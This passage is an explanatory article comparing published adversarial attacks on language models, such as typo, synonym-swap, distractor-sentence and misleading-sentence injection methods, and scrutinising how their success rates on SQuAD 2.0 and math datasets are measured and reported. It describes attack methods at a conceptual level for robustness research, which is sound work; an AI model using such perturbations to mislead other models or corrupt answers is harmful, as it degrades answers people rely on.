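# Comparing Adversarial Attacks on SQuAD 2.0 and Math QA Across Papers

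## What does a paper compare when it claims the strongest attack?

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate change to the model's input that is meant to cause a wrong answer while leaving the right answer the same. Researchers use these attacks to test how robust a model is, meaning how well its answers hold up when the wording of a question changes. A paper that proposes a new attack usually has a table comparing its success rate with those of older attacks. If the new attack has the highest rate, the paper may claim the state of the art, meaning that its attack does better than every earlier one on a stated test.

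Two tests recur in these tables: SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and a set of mathematics problems called "Math" or "Math QA". The claim to the strongest attack rests on one number being larger than another. It is harder to check whether the two numbers measure the same thing, because that depends on how the authors obtained each of them.

### An attack on one question

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, give an example that starts from a school arithmetic problem. A hotel has 13 rooms for couples and 14 single rooms. Isabelle runs a bath for every guest, using 10 ml of bubble bath in each. How much does she need when the hotel is full? There are 26 guests in the couples' rooms and 14 in the single rooms, so she needs 400 ml for 40 baths.

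The attack keeps the numbers but replaces "works" with "is employed", "runs" with "prepares" and "single rooms" with "single accommodations". A person who reads the new version still calculates an answer of 400 ml, but Zhang and colleagues report that the changes are enough to mislead certain language models.

The model under attack is called the victim model. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered questions it answers correctly, and its attacked accuracy is the share it answers correctly after the questions are altered. The attack success rate, or ASR, is usually the fraction of the clean accuracy that the attack removes. For example, *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a clean accuracy of 68.30% and an attacked accuracy of 14.00% on SQuAD 2.0 for a victim labeled ChatGPT-3.5. The attack removed 54.30 of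 the 68.30 points, which gives an ASR of 79.50%.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to the text would worsen its answers most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text and read the reply, which is all that the makers of closed models such as GPT-4 allow. Some black-box attacks query the victim model repeatedly and keep the changes that worsen its answers. Others write the altered text without querying the victim model, often using a helper model, a second model that writes or ranks candidate inputs.

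One last term is baseline: the result of a competing method, against which authors set their own.

### The seven older attacks

Many of the baselines in this literature go back to *PromptRobust*, a benchmark by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) that later papers mostly cite by its original name, PromptBench. Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate the typos and odd phrasings that ordinary users produce and measure how far these lower a model's scores. They were not trying to build the strongest possible attack.

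Zhu and colleagues also chose an unusual target, the instruction. The input to a language model often has two parts, an instruction ("solve the following problem") and a question. The hotel example is a question attack because it alters one question. Zhu and colleagues ran instruction attacks, which alter the instruction and leave every question unchanged. They reasoned that one instruction serves a whole set of questions, so a single bad instruction can spoil many answers. They adapted other researchers' published black-box methods for altering individual questions.

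TextBugger and DeepWordBug add, delete, repeat or swap letters so that a word looks mistyped. Zhu and colleagues capped DeepWordBug at 30 character edits. For TextBugger, they required the new instruction to stay close in meaning to the old one, as measured by a program that scores how similar two sentences are.

TextFooler and BertAttack replace whole words. TextFooler looks for synonyms, while BertAttack takes its candidates from BERT, an older language model trained largely to fill in blanks, so its replacements fit the surrounding text.

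CheckList and StressTest keep the instruction intact and add irrelevant text at the end. CheckList adds a random string of ten letters and digits, and StressTest adds an empty phrase such as "and true is true", sometimes five times.

The semantic attack rewrites the whole instruction. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce ten versions in each of six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, then translated them back into English with Google Translate. This changes the phrasing but keeps the request the same.

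The table below shows how each attack changed one instruction, "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". The three columns on the right give the average performance drop rate (PDR), the relative fall in a task's score when the altered instruction replaces the clean one.

| Attack | Change to the example | All 13 datasets | SQuAD 2.0 | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
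| TextBugger | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% | 9% | 18% |
| DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" | 31% | 25% | 49% |
| BertAttack | "sum" for "answer" | 33% | 31% | 42% |
| CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| StressTest | adds "and false is not true" | 11% | 2% | 13% |
| Semantic | "Compute the result of" | 22% | 8% | 23% |

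Replacing words lowered performance the most on average, while appending text barely lowered it on SQuAD 2.0. But these averages cover several models and styles of instruction, and the individual results vary widely. BertAttack's average drop of 33% includes a drop of 84% for Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, and 16% for Google's Flan-UL2. It therefore makes little sense to describe BertAttack's strength without naming the model it attacked.

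### Four later attacks

From 2024 on, Chong Zhang and Xiaobo Jin of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University and their coauthors published a series of new attacks and compared each one with the older attacks. Zhang is listed first on all these papers, and Jin is the corresponding author.

G2PIA (goal-guided generative prompt injection attack), released in April 2024, adds a confusing sentence to the question. It takes the question's first subject, verb and object, keeps the subject, replaces the other two with synonyms and adds a random number between 10 and 100. A helper model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a sentence from these parts and retries until the sentence is related closely enough to the question to meet a set threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that sentences too distantly related to the question did less damage, and they suggest that the attacked model filters out such text as noise.

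The G2PIA paper compares its attack with six of the seven attacks from PromptRobust. The seventh, semantic rewrites, appears in the list of methods but not in the results table. G2PIA has the highest ASR on both tests. On SQuAD 2.0 it reaches 79.50%, compared with 78.59% for TextFooler, the best of the older attacks. On Math it reaches 44.87%, compared with 33.46% for BertAttack, the best older attack on that test.

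Seven months later, the group followed with the target-driven attack (TDA). *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes two variants. Both first calculate a target, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of an ideal attack text, and then choose the candidate text closest to it. In the token manipulation variant, the candidates are copies of the question with synonyms for its subject, verb and object. In the misinformation variant, a helper model writes misleading sentences about the question's subject, and the chosen sentence goes in front of the question. The templates draw on a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to get round a model's safety rules.

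TDA's synonym variant reached an ASR of 79.05% on SQuAD 2.0 and 81.48% on Math, while its misleading-sentence variant reached 83.02% and 53.82%. Which variant is stronger depends on the dataset, so "the TDA result" is ambiguous without the variant's name.

AGBS (adaptive greedy binary search) dates from June 2025. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2026), a revision of the original paper, renames the method AGLS (adaptive greedy local search). The revision appeared on 5 July 2026 at the IEEE International Conference on Multimedia & Expo in Bangkok, and the hotel question is one of its examples. It describes a program that blanks out verbs and plural nouns and uses BERT to produce a ranked list of replacements for each blank. At the end of every clause, the program checks how close the new text still is to the original. If the meaning has drifted too far, the program moves up the list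 to a safer word. If the drift is well within the limit, it moves down to a riskier one.

In the revision, Zhang and colleagues call AGLS "a new state-of-the-art method for semantic-preserving adversarial attacks". The claim rests on a table of results for GPT-3.5-turbo with nine competitors: the same six older attacks, G2PIA, TDA and a 2023 method called BeamAttack. On Math, they report an ASR of 60.61% for AGLS and 53.82% for the runner-up, TDA, using the figure for TDA's misleading sentence. The table omits the 81.48% they had reported for TDA's synonym variant on a test also called Math, which would have put TDA ahead of AGLS in that column.

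### Quoted and rerun baselines

Authors can fill in the rows for competing methods in two ways. They can copy a result from an earlier paper (a quoted baseline), or they can run the competing attack themselves on their own questions and against their own victim (a rerun baseline).

Quoting an earlier result is cheaper than rerunning the attack, and it is legitimate if the earlier experiment matches the new one. Rerunning can be expensive, especially with commercial models that charge for every call. Zhu and colleagues built their altered instructions against ChatGPT and then tested them on GPT-4, because attacking GPT-4 directly would have taken too many queries and cost too much. They cautioned that GPT-4 might have appeared robust only because the instructions transferred badly.

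Rerunning a competitor's attack does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because authors who know their own method well may run the competitor's with unsuitable settings. But a rerun lets them hold the conditions constant and report them, whereas with a quoted figure they depend on whatever the earlier paper recorded.

Readers need to know whether a paper copied its figures for older attacks or ran those attacks again, and the wording does not always make this clear. In the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues write that Microsoft's PromptBench uses the listed attacks against ChatGPT-3.5, and that "for fairness" they tried their own method on ChatGPT-3.5 too. This suggests that the older figures came from PromptBench. But they then attribute small differences in clean accuracy between the rows to counting clean and attacked accuracy together for each algorithm, which sounds more like fresh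 runs. The TDA paper repeats the remark about PromptBench and adds in a footnote that its experiments switched from a later version of the model to ChatGPT-3.5 to keep the comparison fair.

Zhang and colleagues were more direct in the AGBS version, where they took the older attacks' success rates from PromptBench. They also named SQuAD 2.0 and Math QA as their "Baseline", which is a different use of the word: it refers to the tests, and not to the results of competing methods. The AGLS revision has only that the comparison follows "the evaluation protocol of PromptBench". One can follow a protocol by running everything again or by copying results that someone else obtained under it, so the phrase alone does not tell a reader which figures are new. (The reference attached to it is to a 2024 paper about a software library, also called PromptBench, and not to the 2023 benchmark.)

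### What has to match

A higher success rate shows that one attack is stronger than another only if the experiments match on the other factors that affect the result. Five of these factors matter most.

Comparing two attacks requires the same questions, the same rule for marking an answer right, and the same metric. Papers that both report results on "Math" may still use different questions or marking rules. PDR and ASR both measure a relative drop in performance, but on SQuAD 2.0 Zhu and colleagues calculate PDR from a score that gives partial credit, whereas ASR in the later papers counts each answer as either right or wrong.

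The victim model also has to be the same, and sharing a general name like GPT-3.5 doesn't guarantee that. Companies sometimes replace the model behind such a name, and each dated version, or snapshot, may react differently to the same text.

The methods in these tables also differ widely in query budget, the number of times an attack may call the victim model. An attacker who can test a thousand rewordings and keep the most damaging one has an advantage over one who gets a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues put the average at about 100 passes through the dataset for each altered instruction, while G2PIA composes its sentence without calling the victim at all.

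The last condition is which changes an attack is allowed to make. With no limit, an attacker could swap the hotel problem for a different one and be credited with a success every time the victim solved the new problem correctly. Real attacks have limits, but these differ. In Zhu and colleagues' setup, TextFooler may only replace words in the instruction, and the result must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original sentence. G2PIA may add a whole sentence to the question, with a new number in it. If G2PIA has the higher ASR, it may be the better method, or its looser limits may explain the lead, and a reader can't tell which from the two success rates alone.

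## Do "SQuAD 2.0" and "Math" name the same test in every paper?

"SQuAD 2.0" refers to the same dataset in all of these papers, although the scoring rules and the samples of questions differ. "Math" refers to one of three mathematics datasets, depending on the paper, and the columns headed "Math" appear to put results from different datasets side by side.

### What SQuAD 2.0 contains

SQuAD stands for Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each item has a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it. In the first version, from 2016, the answer was always a span, which is a run of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. The question asks what country Normandy is in, and the answer is the span "France".

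A system could do well on the original SQuAD questions by picking whichever phrase looked most like an answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) made this harder by keeping the roughly 100,000 original questions and adding more than 50,000 that the paragraph doesn't answer. Paid online workers wrote the new questions to resemble the answerable ones, using paragraphs that contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, the tempting answer to "What is France a region of?" is "Normandy", but the correct response is to give no answer. A system that scored 86% on the older version scored only 66% on SQuAD 2.0.

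Some of the labels in SQuAD 2.0 are wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues read a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable and judged that seven did have an answer in the paragraph.

Both versions of SQuAD appear in the paper on AGBS and its revision AGLS. Zhang and colleagues use the 2016 version for their main results and SQuAD 2.0 to compare their attack with others. Their 37.44% success rate against GPT-4 therefore comes from a different test than their 83.09% against GPT-3.5-turbo.

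### How to mark a wordy answer

SQuAD's official scoring program calculates two measures. Exact match gives full credit if the reply is identical to the reference answer, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the reference)

On an unanswerable question, both measures give full credit for an empty reply and none for anything else.

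This works well for systems that copy a span, but chat models tend to answer in sentences. If a model replies "Normandy is located in France", exact match gives it zero. F1 gives it 2 × 1 ÷ (5 + 1), or 0.33, because only one of its five words is in the reference. A lenient judge (a person or a second language model that grades a reply by its meaning) would accept it.

Zhang and colleagues used a different rule for AGBS and kept it in the revision. The reply must contain every word of a reference that has one or two words, and at least three words of a longer one. The table shows the result of applying each method to four replies.

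| Question | Reference | Reply | Exact match | F1 | AGBS rule | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what country is Normandy located? | France | France | 1 | 1.00 | right | right |
| In what country is Normandy located? | France | Normandy is located in France | 0 | 0.33 | right | right |
| When were the Normans in Normandy? | 10th and 11th centuries | 11th and 12th centuries | 0 | 0.75 | right | wrong |
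| What is France a region of? | (no answer) | Normandy | 0 | 0 | right, if the reference is blank | wrong |

The third reply has the wrong dates but passes the AGBS rule because it shares "11th", "and" and "centuries" with the reference. It also has a higher F1 score than the correct sentence about France.

The last row depends on how the experimenters stored unanswerable questions. If the reference is blank, there are no words for the reply to miss, so the AGBS rule would accept any reply. Zhang and colleagues may have avoided this by removing these questions or using a word such as "unanswerable" as the reference, but their marking rules don't cover the case. They prompt OpenAI's models for "a brief answer directly" without mentioning that a question may have no answer.

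Whether an attack seems to work can depend on the measure. Suppose a model answers "France" to the original input and "Normandy is located in France" to the altered one. Both answers are correct, but the attack succeeds completely under exact match, lowers F1 by 67%, and fails under the AGBS rule or a lenient judge.

Zhu and colleagues scored SQuAD 2.0 by F1, so some of the performance drops they report may come from replies that became longer but were still correct. In the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues count a reply as correct when it equals the reference, but their definition doesn't specify how to compare a whole sentence with a short phrase. The two teams could therefore have published different results even if they had attacked the same model with the same text.

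Numerical answers are easier to mark, but format still matters. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes, under the heading "Grading Issue", a question about when to start making a cake that takes three hours and must be ready by 5:00 pm. The answer key has "2", and one model answered "2:00pm". In the AGLS paper, Zhang and colleagues extract the number from the reply and treat any difference from the key as an error, even one of formatting. Under that rule, an attack could count as successful just by changing how a model writes a number.

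### Three mathematics datasets

The math dataset in PromptRobust is DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues wrote programs to generate its school-level problems in areas such as arithmetic, algebra, calculus and probability (*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, 2019). One problem is "Solve −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 for r", and the answer is 4. Other answers are formulas or the word "True" or "False".

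The same program produces the question and its answer, so no human annotator can mislabel an item, although a bug could affect many items at once. The problems come from the school curriculum, but many involve numbers that are hard to handle without a calculator. ChatGPT averaged only 13.14% on the sample that Zhu and colleagues used.

MATH, in capitals, is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. There are six pairs of different colors and one pair of yellows, so the answer is 7.

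MATH has five levels of difficulty, and the hardest problems are well beyond ordinary schoolwork. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested people on a sample, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist scored 90%. Many answers are fractions, roots or formulas, so a marking program must recognize different ways of writing the same value rather than only compare numbers.

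MathQA has about 37,000 word problems, each with five answer options. In *MathQA*, Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) took these problems from an older collection of questions in the style of American graduate admissions tests and annotated each one with a step-by-step calculation.

Some of these calculations are wrong. *Techniques to Improve Neural Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) reproduces two MathQA problems with their answers and calculations. In one, six workers should finish a job in eight days, but four more join them after three days, and the question is how many more days they need. The job takes 48 worker-days. After three days, 18 are done and 30 are left for ten workers, so the answer is 3 days. The listed answer is 2.5 because the calculation adds the four new workers to the eight days instead of to the six original workers, and so divides 30 by 12.

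One bad item doesn't tell us how common such errors are, but it shows why the source of the reference answers matters. An experimenter who takes the answer from the annotated calculation will mark a model wrong for answering 3, while one who uses the original multiple-choice key may not. If the model answers 2.5 to the original question and 3 to the reworded one, the first experimenter will count a correction as a successful attack.

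Scores also depend on whether the test provides answer options. A model guessing among five options will be right about 20% of the time, but one that has to produce the number itself will rarely be right by luck. For numerical questions, the AGLS paper prompts the model to give the number directly, without intermediate steps, which is a different task from choosing an option.

### Which dataset is in the "Math" column?

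The table shows the names that the authors use and the datasets that they cite.

| Method | Name in the results | Dataset cited | Stated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | Math | DeepMind Mathematics | 160 |
| G2PIA | Math | MATH | 300 |
| TDA | Math | MATH | 300 |
| AGBS | Math QA (main results), Math (comparison) | MathQA | 300 |
| AGLS | Math QA (main results), Math (comparison) | MathQA | 1,000 |

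In the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues say they compare attacks on SQuAD 2.0 and MATH. But the older attacks' figures seem to come from PromptRobust, which did not test those attacks on MATH. If so, the "Math" column compares older attacks on computer-generated exercises with G2PIA on competition problems. If Zhang and colleagues instead reran the older attacks on MATH, the column may be consistent. The TDA paper also cites MATH and has the same problem.

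The meaning of "Math" is even less clear in the AGBS paper. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues call the test Math QA but label the column "Math", and they credit some of its figures to PromptRobust. The AGLS revision keeps the heading. It lists MathQA among its datasets and cites neither MATH nor DeepMind's dataset. Yet the column also has rows for G2PIA and TDA, whose own papers cite MATH. Judging by the citations, the column could contain results from all three datasets.

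However, the citations may not reliably identify the data the papers used. The G2PIA paper describes GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as a training resource of 800 billion words, while the AGLS paper says it has 8,000 problems. The G2PIA paper also gives an example from its "Math dataset" about a cobbler who mends three pairs of shoes an hour. He works eight hours a day from Monday to Thursday and three hours on Friday, so he can mend 105 pairs. This looks much more like a GSM8K problem than a competition problem, although the paper reports GSM8K results separately. One example can't settle which dataset supplied the 300 questions, but it is a reason to check the code or question files before relying on the citation.

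The choice of dataset also affects how much usable text an attack has. The hotel problem from the previous section has plenty of verbs and plural nouns for AGLS to replace, while DeepMind's pair of equations has one verb, "solve", and no plural nouns. The equations also give G2PIA very little material for its extra sentence. Instruction attacks don't have this problem, since an instruction is ordinary prose whatever the question looks like. A question attack could therefore do well on word problems and badly on DeepMind's exercises even if the victim model were equally accurate on both without an attack.

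### Which questions did each team use?

None of the teams ran its attacks on a whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues chose 200 questions at random from the SQuAD 2.0 validation set. For mathematics, they picked 20 types of problem and took five or ten examples of each, for a total of 160, so twelve types must have supplied ten problems each and eight types five. Their "Math" score therefore depends on which types they picked and on the double weight given to twelve of them.

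Zhang and colleagues drew 300 questions at random from each dataset for G2PIA, TDA and the first version of AGBS. The AGLS revision gives the number as 1,000, but some of its results don't fit that number. For example, it reports that Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answers 13.67% of the unaltered Math QA questions correctly. Each answer is marked right or wrong, so this result can't come from 1,000 questions, where it would mean 136.7 correct answers. It does match 41 correct answers out of 300, and the first version of the paper reports the same percentage.

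In the revision's main Math QA results, six of the nine models show the same pattern, with all their accuracies before and after the attack ending in .00, .33 or .67. On GSM8K, every accuracy in the main results is a multiple of 2.5 points, which is consistent with a sample of 40 questions. Zhang and colleagues don't explain these patterns.

The G2PIA results have a smaller mismatch. The clean accuracy of 21.33% on Math corresponds to 64 of 300 questions, but no whole number of questions out of 300 gives the attacked accuracy of 11.76%, since 35 would be 11.67% and 36 would be 12.00%. Zhang and colleagues calculate their success rate from the 11.76% figure.

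Testing on a random sample is a reasonable way to save money, and attacks can be compared fairly if they all run on the same sample. If a team draws its own sample and compares the result with a figure from another team's, the questions may differ in difficulty, subject or how much text the attack can change. On SQuAD 2.0, the share of unanswerable questions may also differ. It is about half in the validation set and about a third in the larger training set, so a random sample of 300 would include roughly 150 unanswerable questions if drawn from the validation set and 100 if drawn from the training set. Zhang and colleagues don't say which set they sampled for G2PIA.

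The AGLS paper shows how much a new sample can change the results. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of replacement words that their program considers, which affects the attack but should not affect how well the victim model answers unaltered questions. But the clean accuracy of Llama 3.2-3B on GSM8K ranged from 25% to 55% across the five settings. Zhang and colleagues attribute such changes to random sampling and argue that the attack success rate corrects for them because it divides by clean accuracy.

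That corrects for how many questions the model got right at the start, but not for which ones. Suppose an attack makes a model miss half of the easy questions it had answered correctly and 90% of the hard ones. If 80% of the correctly answered questions in a sample are easy, the success rate will be 58%. If only 40% are easy, it will be 74%. This 16-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. The size of the gap that chance alone is likely to produce depends on the sample size, which a later section covers.

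Publishing the list of questions would remove this uncertainty. Every question in SQuAD 2.0 has its own identifier, so a file with 300 identifiers would let another team run its attack on the same questions. The AGLS paper links to a repository, which it describes as containing the code, the configuration files and a subset of the altered questions. The subset helps show what the attack does, but to repeat the test, another team would need the complete list or code that reproduces the same random draw.

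## How is attack success calculated, and how does clean accuracy affect it?

Attack success rate can be calculated in several ways, so two teams could attack the same model with the same altered questions, mark the replies the same way and still publish different rates. Most of these methods divide by clean accuracy, the model's accuracy before the attack, so the result also depends on that figure. In these papers, the clean accuracy of models labeled ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 on "Math" ranges from 13% to 89%.

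### Absolute drop, PDR and ASR

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy. In the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, answered 79.33% of the Math questions correctly before the attack and 52.44% after it, an absolute drop of 26.89 percentage points.

PDR and ASR are relative measures:

PDR = 1 − (total score with the altered instruction ÷ total score with the clean instruction)

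ASR = 1 − (attacked accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

For Llama-2-7B-chat, the ASR is 1 − 52.44 ÷ 79.33, or 33.90%, so the attack removed about a third of the model's accuracy. PDR and ASR are calculated the same way except on tasks where Zhu and colleagues give partial credit, such as SQuAD 2.0 and translation.

Both formulas use only two totals, so a reader can check their results from a published table, but the totals don't show what happened to each question.

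### Answers that change in both directions

An attack can make a right answer wrong, but it can also accidentally correct a wrong one. The table therefore sorts questions into four groups, a to d, by whether the model answers correctly before and after the attack. The counts are invented and show the same attack on a weak model and a strong one, with 300 questions each.

| Before the attack | After the attack | Group | Weak model | Strong model |
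|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | a | 32 | 120 |
| right | wrong | b | 32 | 120 |
| wrong | right | c | 12 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | d | 224 | 57 |

For both models, the attack changes 50% of correct answers to incorrect ones, calculated as b ÷ (a + b), and about 5% of incorrect answers to correct ones.

Now take the ratio of the two accuracies instead. If N is the number of questions, clean accuracy is (a + b) ÷ N and attacked accuracy over all the questions is (a + c) ÷ N. N cancels, which leaves:

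1 − (a + c) ÷ (a + b) = (b − c) ÷ (a + b)

By this measure, the attack scores (32 − 12) ÷ 64, or 31%, on the weak model and (120 − 3) ÷ 240, or 49%, on the strong one. It scores lower on the weak model because accidental corrections are subtracted, and a weak model starts with many wrong answers and few right ones.

The size of this effect follows from clean accuracy. Let p be clean accuracy, f the share of right answers that the attack spoils and g the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then:

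(b − c) ÷ (a + b) = f − g × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the attack corrects 5% of the wrong answers, the ratio measure is about 1 point below f when clean accuracy is 80%. It is 18 points below f at 21.33%, the clean accuracy on Math in the G2PIA paper, and 33 points below at 13.14%, the clean accuracy on Math in PromptRobust.

An attack sometimes corrects a wrong answer by accident. Zhu and colleagues show a question about a minnow and a duck that a model got wrong with the clean instruction but right when "and true is true" was added to the end of the instruction. They also gave GPT-4 sentiment questions that other researchers had altered to mislead models, and adding CheckList's random string to the instruction raised its accuracy from 63.51% to 69.59%. When they tested Vicuna with instructions that BertAttack had altered to mislead Flan-UL2, its PDR averaged −70%. A negative PDR means that the altered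 instruction helped. The share of spoiled answers can never be negative, so it can't show this kind of improvement.

### Formulas and printed results that disagree

The G2PIA paper defines attack success rate (ASR) in two ways that give different results. Zhang and colleagues first divide the number of wrong answers after the attack (b + d) by the number of test questions (N). They then define ASR as 1 − (attacked accuracy ÷ clean accuracy).

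On SQuAD 2.0, G2PIA's attacked accuracy is 14.00%, so the first formula gives 86.00%. The second formula, which also uses the clean accuracy of 68.30%, gives 79.50%, the figure in the results table. On Math, the first formula gives 88.24% and the second gives 44.87%, which is again the figure in the table.

The first formula would be a poor measure because it credits the attack with every question that the model had already got wrong. An attack that changed nothing would score 31.70% on SQuAD 2.0 and 78.67% on Math. (The paper's formula for clean accuracy is also upside down, with the number of test questions divided by the number of correct answers. The printed clean accuracies are all below 100%, so this looks like a slip in the notation.)

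In the TDA paper, Zhang and colleagues restate the definitions of ASR and attacked accuracy so that they agree. ASR becomes the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong, b ÷ (a + b). Attacked accuracy becomes a ÷ N, which leaves out any question that the model got wrong at first and right afterward. One minus the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy then equals ASR exactly. They use the same definitions for AGLS.

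This changes the meaning of attacked accuracy. For the weak model above, attacked accuracy is 44 ÷ 300, or 14.67%, if it covers all the questions, and 32 ÷ 300, or 10.67%, under the TDA definition. The definition also affects how to read an ASR of 0%, which Qwen2.5-7B has in one AGLS setting because it scores 15.00% on GSM8K both before and after the attack. Under the stated definition, the attack spoiled no right answers. If attacked accuracy actually covered every question, the attack could have spoiled several right answers and corrected an equal number of wrong ones.

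Some of the printed success rates don't follow from the accuracies beside them. In the TDA paper's main results, the misleading-sentence variant lowers GPT-3.5's accuracy on Math from 89.16% to 20.01%, which is an ASR of 77.56%, but the table lists 38.32%. The same table repeats GSM8K's five attacked accuracies under Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, but none of the five success rates for Commonsense QA matches those accuracies.

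In one entry in the AGLS paper, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy falls from 10.00% to 7.50%, and the ASR column lists 2.50. That is the absolute drop in percentage points. The ASR would be 25.00%, which is the drop divided by the clean accuracy.

Another mismatch affects a ranking. In the comparison on SQuAD 2.0, AGLS has a clean accuracy of 71.16%, an attacked accuracy of 12.48% and a reported ASR of 83.09%, just ahead of TDA's 83.02%. But those accuracies give an ASR of 82.46%, which would put AGLS behind TDA. TDA's ASR does match the accuracies in the TDA paper, 71.16% and 12.08%. At least one of the three AGLS figures must be wrong, but it isn't clear from the table alone which one.

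### Why divide by clean accuracy at all?

Zhu and colleagues introduced PDR because their models started from very different scores and their tasks used different scoring rules. With clean instructions, ChatGPT averaged 68.35 on SQuAD 2.0 and 13.14 on Math, both out of 100, and 0.23 out of 1 on one translation set. A 13-point drop would remove nearly all of its performance on Math but less than a fifth on SQuAD 2.0, and would be impossible on the translation scale. PDR divides each drop by the clean score, giving the fraction of performance lost.

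A ratio also partly corrects for differences between samples, since a harder sample should lower both clean and attacked accuracy. In the G2PIA comparison, clean accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 ranges from 68.30% to 72.87%, and Zhang and colleagues write that such differences have little effect on ASR.

Differences in clean accuracy have little effect on ASR for most of that table, but the effect can be larger than the gap between the top two attacks. If G2PIA's clean accuracy had been 72.87%, as in TextFooler's row, and its attacked accuracy had stayed at 14.00%, its ASR would have been 80.79% instead of 79.50%. That 1.29-point increase is larger than G2PIA's 0.91-point lead over TextFooler. In practice, attacked accuracy would probably have risen too, so the real effect would be smaller.

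ASR is much more sensitive to changes in clean accuracy when clean accuracy is low. A one-point change in clean accuracy alone moves ASR by about 0.3 points near G2PIA's SQuAD 2.0 result and by about 2.6 points near its Math result.

The larger difficulty is that ASR and absolute drop can rank attacks differently. If one attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, its absolute drop is 30 points and its ASR is 33%. If another lowers accuracy from 20% to 10%, its absolute drop is 10 points and its ASR is 50%. The second attack has the higher ASR because it removes a larger share of the model's clean accuracy, even though the first causes three times as many additional errors.

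There is a published case of this. G2PIA and AGLS were both tried on GSM8K with a version of GPT-4 that both papers call gpt-4-0125-preview:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Absolute drop | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2PIA | 77.10% | 43.32% | 33.78 points | 43.81% |
| AGLS | 27.50% | 2.50% | 25.00 points | 90.91% |

AGLS's ASR is more than twice G2PIA's, but G2PIA removed more correct answers per hundred questions. AGLS could not have matched G2PIA's absolute drop in accuracy even by making every correct answer wrong, because the model it attacked had a clean accuracy of only 27.5%.

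When clean accuracy is very low, a change in only a few answers can produce a high ASR. On Math QA, Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 66.67% for AGLS against Llama 3.2-3B. The model's accuracy fell from 3.00% to 1.00%, which on 300 questions is a drop from nine correct answers to three. GPT-4o had a larger drop on the same test, about 10 points (from 32.40% to 22.33%), but a lower ASR of 31.08%.

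In the AGLS paper, Zhang and colleagues write that ASR "isolates the attack's effectiveness from the model's inherent accuracy". ASR does remove the difference in scale, but the examples above show that clean accuracy still affects both its size and its meaning. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of success rates in AI red teaming (attacking systems to find their weaknesses) are between unlike quantities. Comparing ASRs from models with clean accuracies of 20% and 90% comes close to this, even when both ASRs follow the same formula.

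### Clean accuracy on "Math"

The table gives the clean accuracy on "Math" of models labeled ChatGPT or GPT-3.5. The last column shows the ASR an attack would have if it lowered that accuracy by 10 points.

| Results | Dataset cited | Clean accuracy | ASR for a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | DeepMind Mathematics | 13.14% | 76% |
| G2PIA | MATH | 21.33% | 47% |
| TDA, comparison of attacks | MATH | 72.30% | 14% |
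| TDA, main results | MATH | 89.16% | 11% |
| AGBS, comparison of attacks | MathQA | 72.33% | 14% |
| AGLS, comparison of attacks | MathQA | 72.30% | 14% |

Different datasets could account for some of this range. But the G2PIA and TDA papers have clean accuracies of 21.33% and 72.30%, even though both cite the same dataset and describe their comparison as an attack on ChatGPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference in the TDA paper. The higher figure in TDA's main results is for a version of GPT-3.5 that they name separately. The next section covers which versions the teams attacked.

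The G2PIA paper's results are also hard to reconcile with one another. Zhang and colleagues list Llama-2-7B-chat at 79.33% on Math and GPT-4 at 44.64%, but on GSM8K they list Llama-2-7B-chat at 44.87% and GPT-4 at 77.10%. Llama-2-7B-chat therefore appears to do far better on competition problems than on grade-school ones. The largest Llama 2 model reaches 94.67% on Math, above the 90% that an Olympiad gold medalist scored on a sample of MATH.

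This is a reason to check the clean accuracy before interpreting the ASR, though it doesn't prove which figure is wrong. One way is to compare the clean accuracy with the score the model's developer published for the same dataset. A large gap in either direction suggests that the questions, prompt or marking differed. The gap doesn't necessarily mean there was an error, because developers often show a model several solved examples first or let it write out its reasoning, and an attack paper may do neither.

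### How prompts and marking change clean accuracy

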